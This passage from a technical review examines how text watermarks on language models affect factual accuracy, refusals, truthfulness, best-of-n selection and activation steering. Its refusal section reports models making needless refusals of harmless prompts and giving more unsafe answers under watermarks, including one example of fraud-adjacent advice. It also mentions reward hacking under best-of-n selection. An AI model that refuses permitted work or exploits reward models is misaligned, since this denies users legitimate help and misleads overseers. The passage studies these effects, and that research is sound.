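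In theory, a watermark that preserves the distribution has no such average effect, but its keyed draw may still produce "21" in a particular text.

### What each watermark cost

The table gives the net losses on Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. SWEET adds the green-list bonus only at high-entropy steps. GumbelSoft is a variant of the Gumbel watermark that produces more varied answers. DiPmark reweights the tokens in a keyed random order and is designed to preserve the distribution.

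| Watermark | 50% detection | 90% detection | 98% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| KGW | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| GumbelSoft | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18.2 |
| DiPmark | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Gumbel | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The other two models gave similar results. At 90% detection, KGW lowered Mistral's score by 14.4 points and Qwen's by 13.7, so the larger model did no better than the smaller ones. KGW degraded numbers and dates more than names and descriptions.

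SWEET lost more than KGW on every model at every detection rate. This is surprising because SWEET leaves predictable steps alone, which should protect facts. Ye and colleagues found that many factual tokens have an entropy above SWEET's threshold, so the watermark still acts on them. For example, a model may spread probability over several plausible dates even when the right one is in its input.

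The task partly explains the losses at 90% detection. Without a watermark, the answers had a perplexity of 1.45, which corresponds to a typical probability of 69% per token. Text this predictable has little room for a watermark, so KGW must have needed a large bonus to reach 90%. At that level, perplexity rose to 12.98, or a typical probability of about 8%, and some of the marked text was visibly broken, such as an answer that begins with "Fasting glucose range". At 50% detection, perplexity was 3.01 and the loss was only 2.1 points. A provider that used a moderate bonus on short factual answers would probably get few errors, but it would miss many of the marked texts.

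### Attention to the source

To look for prefix drift directly, Ye and colleagues measured how much attention the model paid to the relevant part of the passage:

αₜ = Σ Aₜ(j), summed over the positions j that hold the supporting fact

Aₜ(j) is the attention weight from the current step t to input position j, aggregated over the model's layers and heads. In the memo example, αₜ is the weight on the words "May 12".

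In one experiment, the ordinary words of each answer were watermarked, but the watermark was switched off whenever the next token was a fact, so any change in attention at that step had to come from the earlier words. Under all six watermarks, attention to the fact fell as the text before it became easier to detect as watermarked.

A second experiment tested whether the effect builds up. Each prompt contained one block of evidence and three questions, and the target question came first, second or third. At 90% detection, the model attended less to the supporting fact when it answered the target question later. Position made much less difference without a watermark, so longer answers alone do not explain the decline.

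The errors followed the same pattern as the drop in attention, although lower attention does not have to mean more errors, because attention weights are only a rough guide to what a model uses. When the researchers removed the watermark's direct effect on factual tokens under KGW, the remaining loss was larger for facts that came later in the answer. Beyond about 70 tokens, it exceeded the part they had removed. Protecting each date as it comes up may therefore be enough for a one-line answer but not for a long summary.

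### Exempting factual tokens

The first repair leaves factual tokens out of the watermark. Before generation, software extracts names, dates, numbers and identifiers from the passage and puts their tokens in a set F. At each step, the decoder then computes

score(v) = z(v) if v is in F, and z(v) + b(v) otherwise

where z(v) is the score given the text so far and b(v) is the watermark's change to it. On Llama at 90% detection, this cut KGW's loss from 12.9 points to 2.4.

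The formula does not fully explain this success. KGW's b(v) is either zero or a positive bonus, so exempting "12" can only remove a bonus from it, while "21" can still receive one if it does not appear in the passage. In the example with a margin of 2, exempting only "12" would lower its average chance from 81% to 69%. If "21" is also in the passage, perhaps as the date of another meeting, neither token gets a bonus and the chance of "12" returns to 88%.

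Confusion between facts in the same passage may well have been common, since every passage held at least three facts of the same kind. The software may also have switched off the whole watermark at factual steps, as it did in the attention experiment. Anyone who implements this repair should probably switch off the whole watermark at those steps.

The exemption also weakens the watermark, because the detector has no record of which tokens were exempt and counts them all. Suppose a 200-token answer would be 64% green without the exemption, which gives an expected z of about 4.0. If a quarter of its tokens are exempt and turn green only half the time, z falls to about 3.0. At 1% false alarms, the detection rate drops from roughly 95% to 75%. To bring z back to 4.0, the other 150 tokens would have to be about 69% green, which requires a larger bonus and may cause more drift.

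### Restoring attention

The second repair acts inside the model and tries to undo the drift. An attention mechanism first gives each input position a raw score s(j), then converts these scores to weights with a softmax. The repair adds a term λₜ to the scores of the positions that hold facts:

s′(j) = s(j) + λₜ for positions that hold facts, and s′(j) = s(j) for the rest

For example, if one attention head's weight on the facts has dropped from 10% to 6%, a λₜ of about 0.55 restores it. The decoder has no access to the weight from an unmarked run, so it has to estimate the drop. Ye and colleagues used separate data to fit a function that sets λₜ from the watermark score of the text so far and the fact's relative position in the answer.

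Both repairs can run in the same step. The model first processes the passage with the restored attention to produce its logits, and the watermark then skips the factual tokens. Together, the repairs reduced KGW's loss to 0.9 points.

In an appendix example about a patient's blood sugar, the unwatermarked answer gives a fasting range of 145–162 mg/dL, a peak of 210 and a low of 78. The watermarked answer changes these to 145–160, 200–210 and "around 73", and applying both repairs restores all the original values. In a second run on the same facts, where the watermark had garbled the text, the repaired answer recovered the fasting range but omitted the peak and the low.

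### KGW combined with four methods

Ye and colleagues also combined KGW with DoLa and DeCoRe, the general methods described earlier that favour factual tokens by contrasting two predictions. The table shows the results on Llama.

| Condition | Loss at 50% detection | Loss at 90% detection | Perplexity at 90% | Tokens per second at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | | | 1.45 | 1.52 |
| KGW | 2.1 | 12.9 | 12.98 | 1.48 |
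| KGW + DoLa | 1.8 | 9.6 | 2.84 | 1.40 |
| KGW + DeCoRe | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.74 | 1.10 |
| KGW + exempt factual tokens | 1.5 | 2.4 | 6.20 | 1.47 |
| KGW + exempt tokens and restored attention | 0.6 | 0.9 | 5.35 | 1.46 |

DoLa produced by far the most fluent watermarked text but prevented only a quarter of the errors. Its built-in filter may have removed the unlikely green tokens that made the text clumsy, while leaving wrong dates to which the model assigned a high probability. DeCoRe suits this task better because it compares the model with a version that copies less well from the input. It removed three quarters of the loss but slowed generation by about a quarter.

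The table doesn't include DoLa or DeCoRe without a watermark, so we can't tell from it how either method interacts with the watermark. If DeCoRe raises accuracy by g points on unmarked text, its interaction with KGW is 9.7 − g points. DeCoRe would be repairing damage specific to the watermark if g were 0, and improving accuracy equally with or without a watermark if g were 9.7. The missing condition matters less for the exemption, which does nothing when there is no watermark.

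The table also doesn't show how much watermark signal each method removes, because the researchers recalibrated the watermark strength for every condition to reach the same detection rate. That is the right comparison for a provider with a fixed detection target. But a provider that adds DeCoRe to a running system without retuning the watermark needs to know how far detection will fall, and neither the main results nor the appendix includes a detection rate at fixed strength.

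About 115 of TextSeal's 1,000 answers changed in one direction or the other, and with that many changes, chance typically moves the net loss by about a point. The gap between 3.2 for DeCoRe and 2.4 for the exemption could therefore be chance, but the gap between 12.9 and 2.4 is far too large for that.

The full results for the two repairs also vary less than this amount of noise would suggest. Of the 162 net losses across watermarks, models and detection rates, about fifty are below 1 point, yet none is negative. If each came from a single run of 1,000 pairs, some should have fallen below zero by chance.

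### Limits of the experiment

The test favoured the repairs, because the researchers selected its passages with the same kinds of tools that the repairs use to decide which tokens to protect. These tools are a program that recognises names and a set of pattern rules. A fact that they miss, such as a "not" that reverses a doctor's instruction, would get no protection and would also be less likely to appear in the test.

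All the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models usually assign a higher probability to the right answer, which widens the factual margin but leaves less entropy for the watermark. If the provider then strengthens the watermark to keep the same detection rate, the stronger watermark works against the wider margin.

Every condition also used a temperature of 0.7, top-p of 0.9, top-k of 40, a repetition penalty of 1.1 and a ban on repeating any three-token sequence, so the experiment can't show whether the losses would be the same without these settings. The repetition penalty could matter a lot, because some decoding software also applies it to tokens in the prompt, including the facts the model is supposed to copy. If "12" has a logit of 20, a penalty of 1.1 lowers it to 18.2, which is almost as large a change as a typical green-list bonus.

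The ban on repeated sequences probably did not cover the passage. In one example, the unwatermarked model copied the citation "2023 WL 183472 (9th Cir.)" in full, which a ban covering the passage would have prevented.

### Evidence from medical text

An earlier study, *Factuality Beyond Coherence* (Hastuti, Rajagede et al., 2025), tested how watermarks affect the factual accuracy of medical language models. It applied KGW, SWEET, DiPmark and EXP-edit (which follows a long sequence of keyed random numbers) at their default strengths, and GPT-4o scored the outputs. When Meditron 7B answered health questions, its factual accuracy scores fell by 4.8% under KGW, 7.5% under SWEET, 8.1% under DiPmark and 16.3% under EXP-edit.

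The conclusion that watermarks harm factuality more than coherence depends on counting relevance as part of factuality. Averaged over all tasks and watermarks, relevance fell by 12.4%, coherence by 11.6% and factual accuracy by 11.1%.

They also counted disease names that were absent from a human-written reference and far from it in meaning. Their rate rose by 0.6 points under DiPmark and 3.2 under SWEET. In one case, a passage about the decongestant pseudoephedrine led to a mention of amphetamine. But a term missing from the reference isn't always an error, since two good answers can mention different conditions.

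This study is weaker evidence about faithfulness to a source than the Wikipedia test. The health questions came without a passage, so a wrong answer could reflect missing knowledge. Detection rates also varied widely. On one model, with no false alarms allowed, the detector detected 89% of SWEET's answers and 2% of EXP-edit's.

Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, call the study unreliable. They say it used chat models without their proper prompt format, stopped generation after 25 tokens and had no paired baseline for hallucinations. The objection about the 25-token limit seems inconsistent with the published description, in which Hastuti and colleagues generated about 200 tokens for two of their three tasks. It may refer to the released code.

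Their own study covers 18 models of up to 70 billion parameters and two medical exams. On the text-only exam, most models kept their accuracy even when the detector caught about 99% of their answers. Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.4% under KGW, compared with 91.0% without it. Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the Wikipedia test, fell from 72.8% to 64.5%, although another table in the paper lists a drop of only 2.3 points. These answers were usually hundreds of words long, so KGW could reach 99% detection on the 8B model with a bonus of just 2.

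Exam scores did not reflect all of the damage from watermarking. Each question describes a patient, and a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked whether the answers kept to that description. Under a strong SynthID setting, the share of answers that invented a different case rose from 1.6% to 8.4% for Phi-4 14B and from 0.4% to 0.8% for Llama 3.1 70B.

The results for SynthID also help explain the losses in the Wikipedia test. With two competitors per match, the setting that preserves the distribution, accuracy on the text-only exam rose by an average of 0.2 points across six models. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 71.7% with two competitors to 65.0% with three and 48.4% with four. This supports the earlier explanation that SynthID-style watermarks lose accuracy when providers strengthen them in ways that change the distribution.

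Rieff and colleagues also tried to find where the harm occurs. For each of three image questions, they gave Qwen3-VL-32B the first sentence of an answer and let it continue with or without a watermark, using a different key for each trial. On one question, a helpful first sentence raised accuracy without a watermark from 35% to 53%, but accuracy with the same sentence and the KGW watermark was 38%. They conclude that the watermark suppresses useful hints and amplifies misleading ones. However, they did not report the watermark's effect without the added sentence, and it might have lowered accuracy by just as much. Because the experiment fixes the first sentence, it also can't measure drift caused by a watermark changing the opening words.

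For models that reason at length before answering, they found a simpler remedy, which is to watermark only the final answer. With a watermark bonus of 5, watermarking the whole output cut Qwen3.5 27B's accuracy from 94.6% to 77.1%, while watermarking only the answer left it at 94.1%. The detector, which was applied only to the final answer, caught about 99% of watermarked answers either way. In a task with a source document, the model could work out the facts in its unwatermarked reasoning, but it would still have to copy them correctly into the watermarked answer.

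### Context-aware decoding with a watermark

No published experiment appears to have combined context-aware decoding with a watermark. The nearest work is *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which borrows the idea behind KGW for a different purpose. It adds a bonus to the logits of tokens that appear in the source, where KGW uses a secret green list. One version uses a fixed bonus. A second uses a larger bonus when the source changes the model's first prediction more, and a third also favours the source tokens that seem most relevant at each step.

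They compared these boosts with context-aware decoding, but without a watermark. When the source agreed with what Llama 3 8B had learned in training, the fixed bonus gave 73.1% accuracy and context-aware decoding gave 66.8%. When the source contradicted it, the fixed bonus gave 34.9% and context-aware decoding gave 58.5%. Raising the logits of the source tokens is apparently not enough to override something the model has learned strongly, whereas context-aware decoding also subtracts the prediction made without the source.

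At a single step, context-aware decoding takes (1 + α) times the logits with the source and subtracts α times the logits without it. If KGW added its green bonus δ to both sets of logits, the result would contain (1 + α)δ − αδ = δ, the same as if KGW added the bonus at the end. If KGW added δ only to the logits with the source, the bonus would grow to (1 + α)δ, so at α = 0.5 a bonus of 2 would become 3.

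The earlier example, where the memo has "Leeds" but the model's training favours "London", shows the effect on accuracy. The table uses α = 0.5 and a bonus of 2 added at the end, with the two cities as the only candidates. Its values are averages over the cities' possible colours.

| Chance of "Leeds" | No watermark | KGW |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 37.8% | 41.2% |
| Context-aware decoding | 77.7% | 71.0% |

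The watermark pulls both figures towards 50%, so it slightly raises the right answer's chances when the model favours the wrong one and lowers them once grounding has made the right answer more likely. Grounding still helps, but its benefit shrinks from 40 percentage points to 30.

Grounding also weakens the watermark a little. Green tokens average 68.5% at this step with ordinary decoding and 66.0% with context-aware decoding. If every step were like this one, the detector would need about a third more tokens. The loss could be smaller in a real answer, because many steps don't depend on the source, or larger where the source leaves only one plausible word.

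## Refusals, truthfulness and reward-guided selection under a watermark

Whether a model answers a request or refuses it often depends on its first few words, and a watermark acts on those words too. Verma and colleagues tested the effect on four small chat models (Phi-3-Mini, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) by comparing unmarked answers with answers under KGW and under the Gumbel watermark. In their published KGW examples, a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the bonus is 2.

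The experiments used a temperature of 1.0, while many deployed systems run at 0.7 or 0.8. On Llama, the watermarks lowered reward scores appreciably at temperatures above 0.6, so some of the damage would probably remain at those settings.

The truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, has questions that invite common misconceptions, and GPT-4o-Mini scored each answer from 0 to 5 against lists of correct and incorrect replies. The safety test had 3,819 harmful prompts from five collections, and GPT-4o-Mini judged those answers too. The third test measured needless refusals with 680 prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

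### Opposite shifts

Truthfulness fell in all four models, as noted earlier, but refusals moved in different directions.

| Model | Needless refusals, KGW | Needless refusals, Gumbel | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +14.2 | +43.5 | Fewer |
| Qwen2 7B | −7.0 | −9.1 | +1.2 under KGW, +3.9 under Gumbel |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Changed by about 0.4 | Changed by about 0.4 | More |

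Verma and colleagues write these changes with a percent sign, which could mean percentage points or a relative change. Percentage points are much more likely, because an appendix gives a figure of about 100 for Phi-3-Mini's needless refusals, apparently read off a chart of changes, and 14.2% of the 680 harmless prompts is 97. If so, the Gumbel watermark made Phi-3-Mini refuse about 296 more of those prompts and made Qwen2 give about 149 more unsafe answers.

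If every answer were an independent draw, two runs would typically differ by chance by at most 2.7 points on the refusal test and 1.1 points on the safety test. Qwen2's 1.2-point rise under KGW could therefore be chance. Under the same assumption, the other changes for Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2 are probably too large to be chance.

Verma and colleagues call it guard amplification when a model becomes more cautious and guard attenuation when it becomes more compliant. They note that Phi-3-Mini's apparent gain in safety came mostly from refusing more often overall. In one example of attenuation, a user asks Llama how to get a credit card in a dog's name. Without the watermark, Llama answers that this is very unlikely to work, but with KGW it starts by telling the user to get an identification number for the dog.

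### What a single key can do

Verma and colleagues attribute both patterns to the watermark's changes to the token probabilities. This is true for KGW, since the green list is chosen without regard to meaning and can favour a word that opens a refusal or one that opens an answer. But it doesn't explain why one model should become more cautious and another less.

Averaged over many keys, KGW should pull the chance of refusal towards 50%. Suppose a model refuses a harmful prompt if its first word is "I" and complies if it is "Sure", and "I" has a probability of 95%. With a bonus of 2 and a quarter of the vocabulary green, the average chance of refusal falls to 91.5%. On a harmless prompt where the chance of refusal is 5%, it rises to 8.5%. A typical model should therefore give more unsafe answers and more needless refusals. Neither Phi-3-Mini nor Qwen2 behaved like this. In each model, refusals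 seem to have moved in the same direction on harmful and harmless prompts.

A single fixed key could easily produce that pattern. A chat system ends every prompt with the same formatting tokens, so a watermark that takes its seed from them favors the same first words on every prompt in the benchmark. If "I" has a probability of 60%, KGW raises it to 92% when only "I" is green and lowers it to 17% when only "Sure" is green.

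Under the Gumbel watermark, a fixed key sets a cut-off for refusals. Suppose the key assigns 0.9 to "I", which starts a refusal, and 0.3 to "Sure", which starts an answer. The model then refuses every prompt that it had more than an 8% chance of refusing. If the two numbers are swapped, the cut-off is 92%. Over all possible keys, the cut-off is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average refusal rate matches that of the unwatermarked model, but a benchmark run with one key tests only one cut-off.

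This would also explain why Llama and Mistral barely changed on the harmless prompts. They seldom refused such prompts without a watermark, so few prompts lay near any likely cut-off. Phi-3-Mini refused many more, so its refusal rate could change more. Real refusals depend on more than one word, but *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) describes safety alignment as concentrated in a few tokens near the start of the answer, where a shared seed would matter most.

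The direction would then depend on the combination of key and model. Each model family has its own vocabulary and formatting tokens, so the same key assigns different numbers to "I" in Phi-3-Mini and in Qwen2. Both watermarks moved Phi-3-Mini towards refusal and Qwen2 away from it. This might reflect a tendency in the models themselves, but the two watermarks would also agree on both models one time in four if each direction were a coin toss.

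Results on other models are mixed. Qwen2.5 14B became more cautious under KGW, while Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 27B gave more unsafe answers under both KGW and Gumbel. In a series of Qwen2.5 models, larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under KGW and more under Gumbel. These models share a vocabulary, so a single key could bias all of them in the same direction, which makes the series weaker evidence than the number of models suggests.

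If the fixed key is the cause, refusal rates could jump when a provider changes its key, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic gave no refusal rates when it announced its watermark. User ratings would be a poor way to detect such a jump, because few ordinary conversations involve requests the model might refuse.

### Choosing the best of several marked answers

Verma and colleagues' remedy, which they call Alignment Resampling, is best-of-n with a reward model called ArmoRM.

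They also derive a bound on how much this helps:

E[reward of the best of n marked answers] − E[reward of one unmarked answer] ≥ C√(log n) − ε

Here ε is the average reward lost to the watermark, and C is σ/√(π ln 2), or about 0.68σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. (The appendix defines ε with the opposite sign, but the proof works only if ε is the size of the loss.) The proof adds two differences in reward. Replacing one unmarked answer with one marked answer loses ε, and then choosing the best of n marked answers gains at least C√(log n). The second step assumes that the rewards are independent and normally distributed.

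| n | Gain in the bound | Exact gain for normal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.56σ |
| 4 | 0.80σ | 1.03σ |
| 8 | 0.98σ | 1.42σ |
| 16 | 1.13σ | 1.77σ |

Two answers are therefore enough if the watermark lowers the reward by less than 0.56σ. The bound is exact at n = 2 but only about half the true value for very large n, although Verma and colleagues describe it as tight for large n.

On Llama, the measured gains followed the bound closely, so at n = 4 they must have been smaller than the exact normal value. This may be because σ included differences between prompts, while best-of-n can gain only from differences between answers to the same prompt. If the model always refuses a prompt, for example, sampling four answers gives no improvement over sampling one.

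Truthfulness at n = 4 matched or exceeded that of a single unmarked answer in all four models, and the three larger models recovered nearly all their truthfulness. Unsafe answers and needless refusals also fell. Verma and colleagues consider n = 2 enough to restore all three properties. A second reward model, SkyworkRM, gave similar results, except that Phi-3-Mini's needless refusals got slightly worse under KGW.

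ArmoRM both selected and scored the answers in the test of the bound, so that test shows only that selection raises the quantity it selects for. The safety and truthfulness results are better evidence because a different model judged them. Choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity did not raise reward under KGW and raised it only a little under Gumbel, so the improvement depends on selecting by the reward model's scores.

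Huang, Block and colleagues warn in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that increasing n can make answers worse through reward hacking, in which selection favours answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Ichihara et al. (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, study versions of best-of-n with an added regularisation term. In their experiment, a simple version based on sentence length did better than the earlier methods. Verma and colleagues' bound concerns the reward model's score, so it does not protect against reward hacking.

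### Detection after selection

The reward model scores responses without the watermark key, so selection should leave most of the watermark in place. The published detection results are for Llama with n = 2 on 1,024 prompts.

| Condition | False alarms | Marked texts missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, one answer | 5.9% | 6.5% | 0.937 |
| KGW, best of 2 | 5.9% | 6.4% | 0.937 |
| Gumbel, one answer | 5.9% | 2.5% | 0.959 |
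| Gumbel, best of 2 | 5.9% | 3.3% | 0.955 |

The change is about one text under KGW and about eight under Gumbel, which could be chance. The false-alarm rate is much higher than the usual 1%. If the scores of marked texts vary as much as those of unmarked ones, a detector set for 1% false alarms would catch about 77% of the KGW texts.

Selection could still weaken KGW at larger n. The more often the bonus forces an awkward word into an answer, the more green tokens the answer tends to have, and the lower a reward model may score it. Selection would then tend to favor answers with a fainter watermark. This effect would be hard to see with only two candidates.

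### The comparison with unmarked best-of-n

Best-of-n also improves unwatermarked answers. Verma and colleagues compare the best of several watermarked answers with a single unwatermarked one, so the watermarked answer takes two or four times as much computation and is chosen by a reward model. They don't report best-of-n without a watermark, the fourth condition needed to measure an interaction between watermarking and best-of-n.

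Suppose σ is 1 and the watermark lowers the average reward by 0.30 without changing σ. The paper's formula then gives the following average rewards, relative to one unmarked answer.

| Condition | One answer | Best of 2 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| Watermarked | −0.30 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

The best of two watermarked answers scores higher than a single unwatermarked answer, so by Verma and colleagues' standard the model has recovered. But the watermark lowers the score by 0.30 in every column. A provider that already used best-of-2 would drop from 0.56 to 0.26 after adding a watermark. Best-of-n compensates for the loss without reducing it, and the interaction between the two interventions is zero.

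Best-of-2 selection can reduce the number of percentage points a watermark adds to the failure rate while increasing the factor by which it multiplies that rate. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer 10% of the time without a watermark and 15% of the time with one, equally on every prompt, and the reward model always scores safe answers above unsafe ones. The user then gets an unsafe answer only if both candidates are unsafe, which happens 1% of the time without the watermark and 2.25% with it. The gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 1.25, but the watermark now multiplies the rate by 2.25 instead of 1.5. If the failures were concentrated on a few prompts that the model nearly always answers unsafely, the gap would shrink much less.

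A shared key can also limit what best-of-n recovers, because a reward model can select a refusal only if at least one candidate contains one. In the example where the key lowers the chance of a refusal from 60% to 17%, it does so for every candidate, so the chance that at least one of four candidates refuses is 52%, compared with 97% for unmarked text.

The results are still useful to a developer who wants safer watermarked text and has the compute for it. Best-of-2 doubles the compute needed for generation, though a server can write both answers in parallel, and it seems to recover at least what was lost to the watermark. These experiments can't show whether the watermark makes best-of-n itself less effective.

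### When all the candidates are the same

KGW leaves token sampling random, but the standard Gumbel watermark gives best-of-n identical candidates. *GumbelSoft* (2024) proposes avoiding this by drawing the token from a softmax of the keyed scores.

Verma and colleagues made the same kind of change, which gives up exact preservation, and their best-of-2 results for Gumbel depend on it. Two versions of their paper give different formulas for this change. The revised version gives token k a weight of p(k)/(−ln r(k)) and draws in proportion to the weights. This is the rule discussed earlier, which lowers a probability of 90% to 81.6%. The earlier version uses weights of r(k)^(1/p(k)), which lower 90% only to about 87.4%, and 99% to 98.6%.

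The choice of formula matters more with a full vocabulary than with two tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 99% and the other 1% is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens. The sampler would pick one of the unlikely tokens about 10% of the time under the revised formula, because a few of them always get an r very close to 1 and so a huge weight. It would pick one about 1.4% of the time under the earlier formula. Text with one stray token in ten would be obviously broken, so the experiments probably used the earlier formula or filtered out unlikely tokens.

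*SOLO* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much variety the standard watermark removes. The study sampled ten answers to each question from five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, at temperature 1, with and without the watermark. With vLLM's default Gumbel watermark, Qwen2.5 7B gave the same short answer all ten times for 99.9% of trivia questions, compared with 36% without a watermark.

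Longer answers vary more because this watermark uses ordinary randomness whenever a context repeats within an answer, and the answers can diverge from that point on. On school mathematics problems, only 8% of requests produced ten identical answers.

They may converge again just before the final answer. If the format requires every response to end with "The answer is", two responses that reasoned differently still have the same last few tokens at that point. The watermark takes its seed from those tokens, so both responses get the same random numbers for the word that matters most. Guo and colleagues call this a template funnel. They give the chance that two responses agree as

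P(agree) = Σπ(a)² + ρκ(1 − Σπ(a)²)

where π(a) is the probability of answer a, ρ is the chance that the two contexts match, and κ is the chance that the responses then use the same random numbers. With two answers at 60% and 40%, independent responses agree 52% of the time. If the contexts always match and there is only one key, they agree every time. vLLM also offers a version that switches to a second key at random, by default on a tenth of the steps. This lowers κ only to 0.82, so the responses still agree 91% of the time.

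The loss for best-of-n can be large. If the right answer has a probability of 40%, ten independent responses will include it 99.4% of the time, while ten identical ones will include it 40% of the time. Guo and colleagues measure this as coverage, the share of questions for which at least one of the ten answers is right. Coverage is the highest accuracy that a perfect reward model could achieve. The table shows the average change in coverage relative to unmarked sampling, and the detection rate at 1% false alarms for Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics answers in JSON format.

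| Watermark | Change in coverage, points | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, one key | −8.2 | 51.6% |
| SynthID-Text | −4.4 | 42.1% |
| GumbelSoft, softer of two settings | −1.9 | 53.5% |
| Gumbel, a different key for each answer | 0.0 | 33.1% |
| Gumbel, shared history of contexts | +0.1 | 28.6% |
| SOLO | +0.2 | 37.1% |

In the worst case, the single key reduced coverage by 21.9 points. SynthID-Text also lost some coverage, because its usual masking works within one response and doesn't stop different responses from sharing random numbers. The last three methods keep the ten answers exactly as independent as unwatermarked ones, so a reward model should find an equally good answer among them.

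They also make the watermark harder to detect. With ten keys, the detector has to try all of them, and to keep false alarms at 1% it must raise its threshold from z = 2.33 to 3.09. With a shared history, the first answer to reach a context uses the watermark there and the other nine use ordinary randomness. Answers to one question share many phrases, so only 53% of the scored tokens carry the watermark.

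SOLO keeps the shared history but makes contexts less likely to coincide. Its seed comes from the last two tokens and two "anchors", which a hash picks from the 30 tokens before them. Two answers get the same seed only if all four tokens match, which raises the marked share to 68%. The detector needs a single key and no access to the other answers. A provider that wants both variety and exact preservation must still accept much weaker detection than the ordinary Gumbel watermark gives.

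Guo and colleagues used no reward model and tested only trivia and mathematics questions. Their results show how much choice a selector would have, but not whether it would choose well or whether selection would restore refusals.

### Rewards at every token

There seems to be no published test of token-level reward guidance together with a watermark.

The closest work uses rewards to train the watermark. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) trains a separate model to decide which tokens are green, with rewards for detectability, robustness and security, and leaves the language model unchanged. *Optimizing Token Choice for Code Watermarking* (2025) trains a policy to decide where to place the watermark in a program and which tokens to favour, with one reward for working code and others for a detectable watermark. Neither method uses a reward model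 to rate candidate tokens for safety or truthfulness during generation.

The effect at a single step can be calculated from the logits. In the harmful prompt where "I" has a probability of 60%, the KGW key favours "Sure" and lowers "I" to 17%. If the reward model's rating adds 2 to the logit of "I", the chance of a refusal returns to 60%. Without the watermark, the same guidance would have raised it to 92%. A developer could reach 92% with the watermark on by doubling the weight on the rating, but the doubled weight would also apply at steps where the key already favours the safer word.

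The order of the steps may also matter. Practical versions of reward-guided selection rate only a few likely candidates. If the decoder picks these candidates after adding the green bonus, a red word that opens a refusal can be left out and never receive its reward. Rating the candidates before adding the bonus avoids this problem. In either order, guidance that makes one word nearly certain reduces the watermark's influence on which word is chosen, just as a grounding boost does.

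Token-level guidance would have two advantages over best-of-n. The reward model scores the watermarked text as it is generated, so guidance can respond to prefix drift before the answer is finished. Guidance also needs only one answer, so it would work with the standard Gumbel watermark, which would preserve the guided probabilities exactly when averaged over keys. With a fixed key, the cut-off would still apply, but if guidance raised the chance of a refusal from 60% to 92%, the share of keys under which the model complies would fall from 40% to 8%.

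## Activation steering combined with other controls

Activation steering acts before the model computes its logits, unlike a watermark bonus or reward guidance. A developer can set the strength of a steering vector, but not how much it raises a particular word's logit.

### From the vector to the logits

Each layer adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream, and passes the total on. A steering vector reaches the end by two routes, because it stays in the stream and also changes what the later layers add. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the steered logits as

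y(c) = W·LN(h + c·v + R(c))

Here h is the residual stream at the steering layer, v is the steering vector and c is its strength. R(c) is everything the later layers add. LN rescales the total to a standard length, and the matrix W turns the result into logits.

R(c) makes the effect of steering depend on the text. Suppose a unit in a later layer passes on its input only if the input is positive, and steering raises that input by 1. If a prompt gives an input of 2, steering raises it to 3 and the unit passes on the whole change. If a prompt gives an input of −3, steering raises it to −2 and the unit still outputs zero. The effect also depends on the size of the activations. Pletenev (2026), in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, found activations with a norm of about 100 at one layer of a small Llama model and about 2,200 at one layer of a small Qwen model. A shift with a norm of 20 is a fifth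 of the first and less than 1% of the second.

For a small enough c, a linear approximation works:

change in l(k) ≈ c·(gₖ(x)·v)

where gₖ(x) is the gradient of token k's logit with respect to the activation, given the text x. The bonus is proportional to c, but it changes with every new x. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a case in which the context drops out. If concepts lie along straight and nearly perpendicular directions, each unit of steering adds a constant amount to the log-odds of the chosen concept.

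The approximation gets worse quickly as the strength grows. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error of a similar approximation by ½·M·‖s‖², where s lists the strengths of all the behaviours and M measures how sharply the layers curve. Doubling every strength at least quadruples this bound. At very large strengths, c·v outweighs both h and R(c), and the logits approach W·LN(v). That expression doesn't depend on the prompt, so the model makes the same prediction whatever the user asked.

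Steering can have surprising effects even when each token's bonus is proportional to the steering strength c. In an invented example, "She felt" could be followed by "fine", "pleased" or "ecstatic", whose logits start at 3, 1 and −2. A vector for joy adds 0, c and 2c to these logits, respectively.

| Strength c | fine | pleased | ecstatic | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% | 0.40 |
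| 2.5 | 27.4% | 45.2% | 27.4% | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 11.8% | 87.6% | 0.40 |

As steering strength increases, a token such as "pleased" gains probability at first and then loses it to "ecstatic". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern in a simplified model, and they also observed it in real language models. The peak comes at a different strength in each context, so a strength that suits one prompt can be too high for another. Entropy also rises and then falls, which affects any watermark applied afterward.

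Steering always acts before a green-list watermark adds its bonus to the logits, so the developer cannot choose the order. Context-aware decoding is more complicated because it runs the model with and without the source text, and steering can shift the two sets of logits by different amounts. For example, if a steering vector raises the logit for "Leeds" relative to "London" by 1.0 with the source memo and by 0.2 without it, the combined shift at α = 0.5 is 1.5 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.4, which is larger than either shift alone.

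### Several vectors at once

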